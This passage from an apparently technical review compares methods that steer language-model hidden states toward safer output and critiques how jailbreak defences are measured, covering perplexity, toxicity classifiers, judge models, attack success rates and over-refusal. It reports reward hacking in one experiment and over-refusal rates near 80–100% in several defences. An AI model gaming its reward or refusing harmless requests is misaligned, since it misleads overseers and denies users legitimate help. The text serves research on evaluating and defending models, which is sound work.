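$$u \leftarrow u + \alpha\,\nabla \hat r(x + u)$$

The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which the predicted reward rises fastest, and α is the step size. The output head then receives *x* + *u* instead of *x*. The update has no penalty for large edits, so Kong and colleagues keep edits small by limiting α and the number of steps.

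The tests used HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations for training models to be helpful and harmless, and SHP, a dataset of preferences between Reddit comments. The table shows how often GPT-4 rated a model's answer above the human-preferred answer in the dataset. The "fixed vector" comes from a linear value network, whose gradient is the same everywhere. The "prompt" is an instruction to be helpful and harmless.

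| Model and dataset | Unedited (%) | Fixed vector (%) | RE-Control (%) | Prompt only (%) | RE-Control and prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, HH-RLHF | 57.6 | 64.3 | 75.6 | 66.0 | 80.3 |
| Falcon 7B, HH-RLHF | 42.3 | 52.6 | 58.0 | 52.3 | 62.6 |
| Vicuna 7B, SHP | 40.3 | 49.3 | 58.0 | 56.6 | 63.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, SHP | 56.3 | 57.0 | 71.0 | 59.6 | 77.0 |

RE-Control beat the fixed vector by 5 to 14 points, so adapting the edit to the state helped. But for Vicuna on SHP, a one-off instruction did almost as well. Controlled decoding, which scores many candidate tokens at each step, reached 74.6% for Vicuna on HH-RLHF. RE-Control reached 75.6%, a difference too small to distinguish with 300 test prompts, but controlled decoding took 32 hours while RE-Control took less than one.

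These are mostly tests of general preference. The closest thing to a safety test used HarmfulQA, a set of harmful questions that weren't in the value network's training data. RE-Control combined with the prompt won more comparisons against the unedited model than the other methods did. But GPT-4 judged relevance, accuracy and helpfulness as well as harmlessness, so a win doesn't show that the answer was safe.

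There is also a problem with using the value network's gradient. An edit after the last layer can only change the probabilities of the next token. Let *Q*(*w*) be the average reward of answers that continue with token *w*, and $\bar Q$ the average of *Q* under the current probabilities. The direction that raises the expected reward fastest is then

$$g = \sum_w p(w)\,\big(Q(w) - \bar Q\big)\,e_w$$

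Moving along *g* favours tokens that lead to better answers than average. The value network instead learns which states tend to come before high rewards. If answers to easy questions get high rewards, its gradient may point partly towards states typical of easy questions. An edit in that direction raises the predicted reward without making the user's question any easier.

### Pref-CTRL

RE-Control learns from the reward of one answer at a time, although both of its datasets consist of pairs in which people preferred one answer to the other. Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026), in *Pref-CTRL*, add two terms to the training loss that use these pairs. With $x^{+}$ and $x^{-}$ for the final states of the preferred and rejected answers, and $x_T$ for the final state of the model's own answer, the terms are

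$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x^{+}) - \hat r(x^{-})\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \big(\hat r(x_T) - \hat r(x^{+})\big)^2$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The margin term on the left rewards the network for scoring the preferred answer higher. The regulariser on the right keeps its score for the model's own answer close to the score of the preferred one. Generation works as in RE-Control, with 100 gradient steps for every token.

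Three language models judged the results on 1,000 prompts per dataset. The table shows how many percentage points Pref-CTRL gained over RE-Control.

| Model and dataset | Llama 3.3 as judge | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) as judge | GPT-5.1 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, SHP | +6.7 | +3.3 | +0.2 |
| Hermes 3 8B, SHP | +0.6 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| Vicuna 7B, HH-RLHF | +1.0 | +0.2 | +1.3 |
| Hermes 3 8B, HH-RLHF | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.5 |

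The gains are consistent but mostly tiny, and the only large one in Llama 3.3's ratings almost disappears in GPT-5.1's. Ashrafi and colleagues mark even the 0.2-point gains as statistically significant, which is hard to believe for a difference of two prompts in 1,000.

On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of questions from 19 categories of harm, Pref-CTRL gained 2 points, for example from 81% to 83%, without further training. These percentages again measure which answer a judge preferred overall, not how many answers were harmful.

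The margin term can lower the win rate when used alone. For Vicuna on HH-RLHF, it reduced the win rate from 85.4% to 82.5% according to the DeepSeek judge, and adding the regulariser raised the rate to 85.6%. Ashrafi and colleagues suspect reward hacking, which means raising a score without improving what the score is supposed to measure.

### BRT-Align

RE-Control and Pref-CTRL edit every token, even in harmless answers. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) introduces BRT-Align, which predicts whether the text is heading towards something unsafe and intervenes only if it is. The name comes from "backward reachable tube", a control theory term for all the states from which a system will reach a failure, such as a crash.

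BRT-Align reads and edits the hidden state at layer 20 rather than at the last layer, so in Llama 2 7B, 12 more layers process the edited state. Karnik and Bansal also trained RE-Control's value network on layer 20 and on the last layer, and found that it detected unsafe text better from layer 20, though poorly from either.

Their definition of "unsafe" depends on a classifier for offensive language trained on about 58 million tweets. Let $s_t$ be 0.5 minus the classifier's probability that the text up to token *t* is offensive, so that a negative value means offensive. A value network learns to predict the lowest value still to come:

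$$m(h_t) = \min(s_t,\ s_{t+1},\ \dots,\ s_T)$$

where $h_t$ is the hidden state at layer 20. If the prediction is above a threshold, the method leaves the state alone. Otherwise it samples random vectors up to a maximum length, adds each to the state, and keeps the one with the highest predicted value. The edits aren't necessarily small. For Qwen2 the maximum length was 100, while the longest layer-20 state had a length of only 80.

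The next table averages results over three datasets. The columns for repaired answers show how many originally offensive answers became inoffensive, and the last two columns cover all answers.

| Model | Repaired by RE-Control (%) | Repaired by BRT-Align (%) | Inoffensive, unedited (%) | Inoffensive, BRT-Align (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 33.4 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 96.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.4 | 73.1 | 90.1 | 95.9 |
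| Ministral 8B | 38.0 | 69.4 | 92.5 | 96.6 |
| Falcon 7B | 16.9 | 54.0 | 96.1 | 97.0 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 40.4 | 67.4 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

BRT-Align repaired far more answers than RE-Control, but Karnik and Bansal ran both methods at layer 20, so the comparison provides little evidence of how RE-Control performs at the last layer.

The effect on benign answers is harder to judge. On Llama 2, the predictor caught 98.5% of offensive answers but also flagged 25% of inoffensive ones. If 14% of answers are offensive, as they were for Llama 2 on one dataset, about 60% of the flags are false alarms. Across all prompts, the average similarity in meaning between prompt and answer barely changed, so most of these unnecessary edits probably did little damage.

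Steering may also have turned 1–2% of answers from inoffensive to offensive. Qwen2 gave offensive answers to 8% of prompts before steering, and steering repaired 84.8% of those answers. If the rest had stayed inoffensive, 98.8% of all answers would have been inoffensive after steering, but only 96.8% were. The other models fell short of their expected figures by 1.1 to 1.4 points. The two sets of results average over different runs, which could explain part of the gap.

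A larger problem is that BRT-Align was trained and evaluated with the same classifier, which measures offensiveness. One of the datasets, UltraSafety, consists of jailbreak prompts that ask for harmful instructions. The classifier rated 96–99.6% of the *unedited* models' answers to them as inoffensive. An answer can politely explain how to commit a crime, so these ratings don't show that the models resisted the jailbreaks. BRT-Align's results are good evidence that it reduces offensive language, but almost no evidence about its effect on compliance with harmful requests.

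### Importance sampling without a value network

An operator who can generate many answers to each prompt does not need to predict the reward in advance. The simplest approach is best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Kanai and colleagues improve on this with adaptive importance sampling on pre-logits (AISP), which uses each round of answers to guide the next.

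AISP keeps one vector $u_t$ for each position in the answer, initially zero. In each round, it draws 32 random variations of the whole sequence of vectors, adds each variation to the last-layer states while the model writes an answer, and gets a reward $r_i$ for each answer. The new vector for each position is a weighted average of the variations:

$$u_t \leftarrow \sum_i \omega_i\, v_t^{(i)}, \qquad \omega_i \propto \exp(r_i / \lambda)$$

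Here $v_t^{(i)}$ is the vector that variation *i* used at position *t*. The full weight also includes a correction that discourages large edits. If λ is small, the best answer gets nearly all the weight, and AISP with a single round becomes best-of-*n* sampling. After 32 rounds and 1,024 answers, AISP returns the answer with the highest reward.

The resulting edit depends on the prompt and the position but not on the words the model has just written. If two variations diverge at the fifth token, the average of their vectors for the sixth token may not suit either text. RE-Control avoids this by recomputing the edit from the model's actual state.

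AISP got a higher reward than best-of-1,024 sampling in 11 of 12 combinations of model, dataset and reward model. Its advantage was smaller when GPT-4 judged the responses. AISP won in nine combinations, lost in one and tied in two, and many of the margins were a few points. For Llama 3 on SHP, AISP's average reward was −1.39, compared with −2.38 for best-of-*n*, and it won 51.3% of comparisons against 42.0%. With the same models on HH-RLHF, the two methods tied at 41%.

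RE-Control scored much lower, with a reward of −9.28 for Llama 3 on SHP. But it generates only one answer, so comparing it with the best of 1,024 mainly shows the benefit of more attempts. All of these experiments measured general preference, though HH-RLHF includes some conversations about harm.

### Minimally Invasive Steering

Searching for high rewards can push the model far from its normal behaviour. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to limit this in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*. Their method, MISVO, also learns one vector per position from repeated rounds of answers, but it moves each vector along an estimate of the direction *g* defined above and penalises changes to the model's probabilities.

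#### The divergence formula

The usual measure of such a change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If *p* is the original distribution over next tokens and *q* the edited one, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_w q(w) \log \frac{q(w)}{p(w)}$$

It is zero if the two are identical and grows as they move apart. To see how it depends on the edit, let $\delta_w = e_w \cdot u$ be the change in the logit of token *w*. The softmax then gives

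$$q(w) = \frac{p(w)\,e^{\delta_w}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_w p(w)\,e^{\delta_w}$$

Substituting this into the divergence leaves two terms, the average logit change under the new probabilities and the logarithm of *Z*:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_q[\delta] - \log Z$$

For small changes, both have a simple expansion in terms of the mean and variance of δ under the *original* probabilities:

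$$\mathbb{E}_q[\delta] \approx \mathbb{E}_p[\delta] + \mathrm{Var}_p(\delta), \qquad \log Z \approx \mathbb{E}_p[\delta] + \tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}_p(\delta)$$

The means cancel, and half the variance remains:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) \approx \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}_p(\delta)$$

Adding the same number to every logit carries no penalty because it doesn't change the probabilities. The penalty is very small for changing the logit of a token that the model would almost never write, and large for changing the logits of likely tokens relative to one another.

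This is why two edits of equal length can have very different side effects. For example, suppose a three-token vocabulary has output-head rows (1, 1), (0.5, −1) and (1, 0) and probabilities of 72%, 1% and 27%. The edit *u* = (1, 0) changes the logits by 1, 0.5 and 1. The two likely tokens rise by the same amount, so the formula gives a divergence of only 0.0016. The edit *u* = (0, 1) changes the logits by 1, −1 and 0. Because the two likely tokens now change by different amounts, the divergence is 0.117, about 70 times as large.

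The formula leaves out cubic and higher-order terms in δ, so it only works for small edits. The exact divergences in the example are 0.0012 and 0.074, well below the estimates. With an edit a tenth as long, the second estimate is only about 4% too high.

For large edits, the formula can also be far too low. Suppose a token has a probability of one in a million and the edit raises its logit by 20. The token's probability jumps to 99.8% and the true divergence is 13.8, but the formula's estimate, half the variance, is only 0.0002. Relying on the formula for a safety edit could therefore leave a serious side effect involving a rare token undetected.

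MISVO makes a further approximation for whole answers. The total divergence sums the changes at every token of the text that the *edited* model writes, whereas MISVO computes its penalty on text that the unedited model writes. Entesari and colleagues prove that the penalty's gradient is accurate to first order for small edits, but they give no such guarantee for large ones.

The formula applies to CALM as well as MISVO. CALM's logit changes are $\delta = -E\Pi(x-\mu)$, so an operator could use the formula to measure the edit's side effects on harmless text and compare values of *K*. The formula also qualifies the case for whitened projection, because whitening can minimise the average squared change to the *states*, but changes of equal size can have very unequal effects on the probabilities.

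#### Results

Entesari and colleagues tested MISVO on SHP and on MBPP+, a set of programming problems with automatic tests. The table gives the average reward on SHP and the share of tests passed on MBPP+ for the best answer each method found. Each method generated 256 answers with the two smaller models and 1,024 with the others. For AISP on MBPP+, the table shows the result from the better of two settings.

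| Model and task | Best-of-*n* | AISP | MISVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B, SHP | 8.70 | 9.09 | 9.29 |
| Gemma 3 4B, SHP | 9.10 | 9.27 | 9.56 |
| Llama 3 8B, SHP | 9.78 | 11.07 | 10.80 |
| Phi-4 14B, SHP | 9.81 | 10.00 | 10.25 |
| LFM2.5 1.2B, MBPP+ | 70.3% | 67.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B, MBPP+ | 73.9% | 74.2% | 76.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, MBPP+ | 73.3% | 70.8% | 73.3% |

MISVO came first in five of the seven rows and tied with best-of-*n* in another. Its lead is partly due to extra computation. On LFM2.5 it took 49 seconds per prompt and best-of-*n* took 24, so best-of-*n* could have generated about twice as many answers in the same time. On Gemma 3 MISVO also needed 38.8 GB of memory, compared with 12.2 GB for best-of-*n*.

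The penalty reduced divergence, as intended, without lowering the reward. In a separate test on 100 SHP prompts, the same search without a penalty reached a reward of 9.31 with a divergence of 162 per answer, while MISVO reached 9.60 with a divergence of 47.5. MISVO's edits were 28% shorter, which alone would have roughly halved the divergence, but it fell by more than two thirds. The rest of the drop must come largely from choosing better directions. AISP had a divergence of 304 and a slightly lower reward.

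These experiments don't test safety. On SHP, the same small reward model guided the search and scored the final answers, so it isn't even clear that people would prefer them.

### Comparison with fixed projection

| Method | Preparation | Generation | Tokens it edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALM | About 10,000 example answers | One answer, at most about 3% slower | All |
| RE-Control | Many scored answers and a trained value network | One answer, taking 1.4 to 2.9 times as long | All |
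| Pref-CTRL | The same, plus pairs of preferred and rejected answers | One answer, with 100 gradient steps per token | All |
| BRT-Align | Many classified answers and a trained value network | One answer, with a search at flagged tokens | Flagged tokens only |
| AISP | A reward model | 1,024 answers | All, up to a length limit |
| MISVO | A reward model or an automatic test | 256 or 1,024 answers | All, up to a length limit |

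The computing time AISP and MISVO need is hard to justify for a chatbot. Kanai and colleagues measured 7.75 seconds for one round of AISP with 128-token answers on an A100 graphics card, so 32 rounds would take about four minutes per prompt. The method could still be useful for a few important outputs or for generating training data.

RE-Control needs much less compute, and its value network can push the state in different directions in different contexts, whereas a linear projection always removes a fixed fraction of each harmful component. But "reward" covers everything people like in an answer, including style and detail, so most of RE-Control's edit may be unrelated to safety. CALM's example answers define its target more narrowly.

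BRT-Align's threshold is a better idea than its classifier. CALM could also use a threshold, applying its projection only when a separate monitor flags the text. This would prevent most of the side effects on harmless answers, provided the monitor raised fewer false alarms than BRT-Align's.

The main risk of using a learned score is that optimisation favours outputs whose scores are too high. Suppose a reward is the sum of an answer's true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same variance. If a search picks the answer with the highest reward out of 1,024, on average half of that answer's lead over the mean reward comes from error.

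In several experiments, edits guided by a learned score produced degenerate or nonsensical text. When Kong and colleagues let RE-Control take too many steps, the reward dropped and then rose again, while measures of variety and relevance fell almost to zero. In Kanai and colleagues' tests on HH-RLHF, RE-Control reduced Gemma 3 to almost pure repetition with one of the two reward models. BRT-Align steered Llama 2 away from a passage about sexual violence by having it ask how the reader would feel as a "5000mm snowstorm". This counts as a success because the classifier doesn't check whether an answer makes sense.

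Keeping the edit small reduces the risk, sometimes without lowering the reward. In one test of AISP, a stronger penalty cut the divergence from 90.6 to 19.3 and left the reward essentially unchanged. A fixed projection can also use the wrong directions, which would damage some answers and miss harm in others. But it doesn't involve searching for an edit that a score overrates, so its errors don't grow with more computation.

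## Measuring harmful output and jailbreak success

Belo and colleagues evaluate CALM with perplexity, a toxicity classifier and a language model as a judge. Most research on jailbreaks reports an attack success rate instead. These measures all have gaps, and an edit can often improve a score without making the model safer. BRT-Align's classifier also has a gap: it checks only for offensive language, so a good score from it provides little evidence of safety.

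### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how unlikely a model finds a given text. For a text of *T* tokens, it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid \text{prompt}, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})\right)$$

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.83. On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.83 equally likely tokens.

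Belo and colleagues compute the perplexity of harmful and harmless answers already in a dataset. They want the edit to raise perplexity on the harmful answers and leave it unchanged on the harmless ones. This takes little compute and needs no judge, but it doesn't show what the edited model would write. The edit might make one wording of a bomb recipe very unlikely without affecting many other wordings.

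Perplexity also weights every token equally, although the first few tokens often decide whether a model complies. If an edit cuts the probability of an opening "Sure" from 50% to 0.05%, the model will almost never start that way, but the perplexity of a 300-token answer that begins with "Sure" rises by only 2.3%. Conversely, an edit that halves the probability of every token in a harmful answer doubles its perplexity, but a model that always picks the most likely token will still write the same answer if each token still ranks first.

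A few extreme values can dominate an average over many answers. When Belo and colleagues removed 20 directions from Phi-3 with ProFS, the harmful answers had a mean perplexity of 123 and a standard deviation of 699. Rescaling by the final normalisation can also distort perplexity.

### Unsafe Win Rate

The Unsafe Win Rate compares the two answers to each prompt. Over *n* prompts, it is the share for which the harmless answer has the higher perplexity:

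$$\text{UWR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{PPL}(\text{harmless}_i) > \text{PPL}(\text{harmful}_i)\big]$$

A lower rate is better. Because each prompt counts once, a few extreme perplexities can't distort the result. But the rate ignores the size of the gap and doesn't show whether the model still works. The lowest rate in CALM's main perplexity test, 0.10%, came from a version of Gemma 2 that was useless. Its perplexity was above 150 for both harmful and harmless answers, and the rate was low only because perplexity was even higher for the harmful ones.

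The rate also depends heavily on the texts. The unedited, safety-trained Gemma 2 had an Unsafe Win Rate of 12% on question-and-answer pairs from LLM-LAT, but 99.6% on HarmfulQA, a set of longer conversations about harmful topics. This gap is more likely to come from a difference in style or format between HarmfulQA's harmless and harmful conversations than from a real preference for harm. Gemma probably assigns a lower probability to the style of the harmless ones.

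A "win" also doesn't mean that the model is more likely to produce the harmful answer, because perplexity is an average per token. A 20-token refusal with a perplexity of 4 has a total probability of about 10⁻¹², while a 300-token harmful answer with a perplexity of 3 has a total probability of about 10⁻¹⁴³. The harmful answer still wins because its perplexity is lower. Comparing total probabilities wouldn't solve the problem, since short texts would nearly always win. Measuring how often a model complies requires generating responses with it.

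### Toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier scores a finished text, usually from 0 to 1. Belo and colleagues use Detoxify, which was trained mainly on online comments, and count the answers that score above 0.5.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) distinguishes toxic wording from harmful help. Instructions for making a poison can be plainly worded, while a character in a story can swear on every line without telling anyone how to hurt people. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of toxic wording without harmful help. A model answered a request for help with sexual harassment by laughing like a villain, swearing, and then breaking the question into fragments. OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags several kinds of harmful text, counted this as a successful jailbreak.

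Souly and colleagues also compared automatic raters with human raters. Five people rated each of 1,361 answers to forbidden requests, and the researchers took the median on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully jailbroken). The table shows how far some of the automatic scores were from that median. A positive bias means the rater overestimated the harm.

| Rater | Bias | Average error, all answers | Average error, answers people rated above 0 |
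|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.484 | 0.580 | 0.372 |
| OpenAI moderation tool | −0.161 | 0.197 | 0.761 |
| GPT-4 with a harmfulness scale | +0.208 | 0.262 | 0.212 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.239 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.196 |

The moderation tool missed most of the harm. On the answers that people found at least partly harmful, its average error was 0.761 out of a possible 1. It still scored better than GPT-4 across all answers because most of them were harmless, and a rater that almost never flags anything gets those right.

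An edit can therefore score very well on a toxicity classifier by removing swear words and insults, which is roughly what LM-Steer's matrix learned to do. There may also be little toxicity to remove. Belo and colleagues found low toxicity counts in most settings even before the edit, and they use Detoxify mainly to check that CALM hasn't made the text worse.

### Language models as judges

A judge is a language model that receives the request and the answer and assesses whether the answer is harmful. Some judges give a single verdict. Others follow a rubric, or break the request into smaller questions and check how many the answer resolves.

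Early checks of automated judges were encouraging. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compared several judges with the majority vote of three experts. The experts agreed with one another 95% of the time, GPT-4 agreed with the vote 88% of the time, and several open judges managed about 80%. The paper then used the judge with the fewest false alarms in its experiments, to avoid exaggerating the success of attacks. That choice is sensible when testing an attack, but the risk is reversed when testing a defence, because every harmful answer the judge misses makes the defence look better.

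Mu compared six evaluation methods on the same human-labelled data, using the same language model for every method that needs one. JADES, which splits each request into weighted questions, was the most accurate, at 92.3% on 400 mixed answers. StrongREJECT reached 89.5% and HarmBench 88.3%. The researchers who developed JADES also created that dataset, which may have helped its score, but JADES also led on a second set of 330 answers, from which other researchers had excluded all refusals.

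Accuracy makes the second set look easier than it was, because only 73 of its answers were successful jailbreaks. A judge that labeled every answer "failed" would be right 78% of the time. The single-verdict judge from JailbreakBench was right 85.5% of the time, but about a third of the answers it labeled successful were failures.

#### Near-random judges

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,642 human labels and found the judges much less reliable. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, their overall accuracies were mostly between 50% and 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Combining several judges didn't help much, since they tended to misjudge the same answers.

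These results don't contradict Mu's as much as they seem to. The researchers had people label only the answers that a version of StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful. This removes the plain refusals, which every judge gets right, and leaves the cases that are difficult for at least one judge. If 50 of 1,000 answers are harmful, a judge that catches 45 of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones is right about 95% of the time, yet fewer than half of the answers it flags are harmful. In the study's data, the counts imply that people considered only about 22% of the flagged answers harmful (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers).

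A judge can be accurate enough to distinguish a vulnerable model from a robust one but too inaccurate to show whether a defence let through 2% or 6% of attacks. Its errors can also reverse a ranking. In one comparison, the attack with the highest measured success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false positives.

#### Judges and edited text

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how judge errors affect a comparison between two systems. Let α be the true share of harmful answers, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. The expected result is

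$$\text{measured rate} = \text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha)$$

In one example, half of each system's answers are harmful and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured harmful rate is still 46% for one system and 60% for the other, because the judge makes different kinds of errors on each.

A judge's errors can also distort a comparison of one model before and after an edit. Suppose 20% of the model's answers are harmful in both cases. Before the edit, the judge flags 90% of the harmful answers and 10% of the harmless ones, giving a measured rate of 26%. The edit makes the model sound more cautious, so the judge now flags only 70% of the harmful answers and 2% of the harmless ones. The measured rate drops to about 16%, although the true rate is still 20%.

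An edit like CALM's, which is meant to add context and warnings, changes the kind of surface features that can sway a judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites a 2025 finding that an apologetic opening alone could shift judges' preferences by up to 98%. In the paper's own results, accuracy also varied with the model being judged. On answers to plain harmful requests, HarmBench's classifier was 45% accurate for Llama 3.1 and 58% accurate for a 27-billion-weight Gemma.

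There is a remedy if people label a sample of answers from each version of the model. The researcher estimates the judge's two error rates separately for each version and solves the formula for α:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{measured rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

For the edited model above, this gives (0.156 − 0.02)/(0.70 − 0.02) = 0.20, which is the true value. The sample has to include answers that the judge labeled safe, because otherwise we can't estimate how much harm it misses. Belo and colleagues used Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights as their judge, and they warn that its labels may differ from people's judgments of harm.

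### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that yield a response judged harmful. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, write it as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\, y\big)$$

Here $f_T(x_i)$ is the model's answer to attack prompt $x_i$, cut off after *T* tokens, and *y* is the harmful behaviour the attacker wants. The classifier *c* returns 1 if the answer shows that behaviour and 0 otherwise. The formula's result depends on the requests, the classifier, the length limit and the number of tries.

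#### Three benchmarks

HarmBench standardises most of these choices. It has 510 behaviours, 400 in text only and 110 that also involve an image, and it reserves 410 for final testing so that nobody tunes a defence on them. A fine-tuned Llama 2 with 13 billion weights classifies the answers, except in copyright cases. An answer counts as harmful if it is a clear attempt to carry out the request, even if the resulting code doesn't run. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to measure a model's safety separately from its skill.

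StrongREJECT uses 313 requests and measures how much the answer would help an attacker. A language model decides whether the answer is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each on a five-point scale that is then converted to 0–1:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

An answer that doesn't refuse scores 0.625 if it is rated 0.75 for specificity and 0.5 for being convincing. A refusal scores 0, as does an answer too vague or garbled to be useful.

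*JailbreakBench* (2024) puts more emphasis on reproducibility. It archives the jailbreak prompts and tracks attacks and defences on a public leaderboard, so that others can rerun a test exactly.

All three benchmarks date from early 2024, but researchers still rely on them. In October 2026, *TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured attack success with HarmBench, and *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) checked a new evaluation method against human labels for HarmBench and StrongREJECT answers. The benchmarks' age is a weakness because their requests have been public for years, and a developer may have trained a model on them, deliberately or not.

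#### Bad requests

A high attack success rate is weak evidence of a successful jailbreak if the requests aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one prompt in a set of 160 supposedly forbidden prompts asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They considered only one of ten prompts about political activities a clear violation of OpenAI's policy.

Belo and colleagues use AdvBench for part of their evaluation. Souly and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among its 520 prompts, so an edit that suppresses this topic gets credit 24 times. One of Mazeika's co-authors also tried to find the requested information with a search engine, spending ten minutes on each of 20 prompts per dataset. The search succeeded for half of the sampled AdvBench prompts and for none of the sampled HarmBench prompts that come with a detailed context.

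#### Length and number of tries

Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the response length limit *T* could shift the attack success rate by up to 30% when the scoring relied on matching phrases. They set *T* to 512 tokens. The limit matters for an edit that makes a model open with long warnings, because the harmful part may come after the cutoff.

The number of tries matters even more. If a prompt has a probability *p* of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one in *k* tries is

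$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If each answer independently has a 1% chance of being judged harmful, the chance of getting at least one such answer in 392 tries is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because a well-known study had compared one attack, scored on the best of 392 answers, with another that got a single answer. The study reported success rates of 89% and 31%, respectively, but these measure different things. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers per prompt from an older Llama 2 model without any jailbreak, 83% of the prompts got at least one answer judged harmful.

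HarmBench avoids this problem by always taking the model's most likely token, which gives one fixed answer per prompt. This can make an edit after the last layer look more effective than it is, because the edit may move a harmful continuation from most likely to second most likely without making it rare. Even if an edit cuts the chance of a harmful answer from 20% to 1%, someone who asks 100 times still has a 63% chance of getting one.

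Small tests can't establish that failures are rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) identifies rare failures as a case where the amount of data limits the conclusion. If a model gives no harmful answers to 100 independent prompts, the true rate could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence). If it gives none to 300, the rate could still be about 1%. For StrongREJECT's 313 requests, Souly and colleagues calculate a margin of up to 0.046 on the average score, which is precise enough to compare jailbreaks but not to certify a model.

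### Broken text

An edit that destroys a model's ability to write would bring the attack success rate close to zero. ACE, the linear edit compared with COCA, showed a milder form of this effect.

StrongREJECT's usefulness score doesn't prevent this, since it gives garbled answers a 0. The score is designed to prevent a different error, counting an attack as successful when the model agrees to answer and then writes rubbish. Souly and colleagues found that this error is common. They tested 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, which has no safety training and answers harmful requests without a jailbreak, and on GPT-4o with ordinary exam questions. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at getting other models to comply tended to make the answers worse.

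Comparing StrongREJECT and HarmBench results can help explain why a score has fallen. If an edit lowers the StrongREJECT score but leaves the HarmBench rate unchanged, the model is probably still complying with harmful requests but giving worse answers. If both fall, the edit may have made the model either safer or incoherent, and someone needs to read the answers to tell which.

Garg and colleagues check for damage directly by measuring how repetitive the edited text is, how much its probability changes, what share of tokens the method edits, and how often an originally safe answer goes wrong. Three of their six settings missed one of the limits they had set in advance, which suggests that such checks find problems.

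Another useful control would be to remove the same number of random directions, scaled to disturb harmless text equally. If harmful answers drop as much as they do when the chosen directions are removed, the chosen directions have little to do with harm.

### Over-refusal

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so that rate alone doesn't show whether the model still answers harmless requests. XSTest and OKTest are collections of harmless requests that touch on sensitive subjects or sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The over-refusal rate is the share of these requests that the model declines.

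A defence can block most attacks and still refuse many harmless prompts. Garg and colleagues reduced attack success on HarmBench to zero in all six settings by adding a refusal direction, but the models refused 92.7–100% of the prompts they had originally handled safely. Some of those refusals were correct, because the prompts include harmful ones that the model had declined from the start. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, switched off parts of their defence one at a time. Two of the reduced versions still blocked about 94% of attacks, but their over-refusal rates rose from 1.4% to around 80%.

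Dang and colleagues also subtract the over-refusal rate from the share of blocked attacks to get a single score, which can hide a trade-off. For one small Gemma model, the score improved by 17.5 points even though refusals of harmless requests rose from 8.7% to 11.7%. Whether that is acceptable depends on who uses the model, so it is better to report both rates.

CALM doesn't aim to make a model refuse, so counting refusals isn't enough to evaluate it. An edited model could respond to every XSTest question with vague advice and never refuse. A judge should also rate whether each answer solves the user's problem.

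### General ability

Tests of general ability use requests unrelated to safety. MMLU has nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. In AlpacaEval, a judge chooses between two models' answers to everyday instructions, so if an edit changes nothing, the edited model should win about 50% of the time against the unedited one.

Multiple choice is a particularly weak test for damage from an edit after the last layer, because the edit can affect only the letter the model picks, whereas small changes add up over a long answer. Long mathematical solutions and computer programs reveal this damage much better, because a single wrong token can ruin them and a program can check the result. Perplexity on ordinary text is a reasonable addition, but it is an average over tokens, so a rare, serious mistake may barely change it.

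### Attackers who know the defence

Many researchers test a defence on a fixed list of published jailbreaks. This shows whether the defence stops those jailbreaks, but real attackers see what fails and try something else. Computer security researchers therefore assume that the attacker knows how a defence works and has plenty of computing power.

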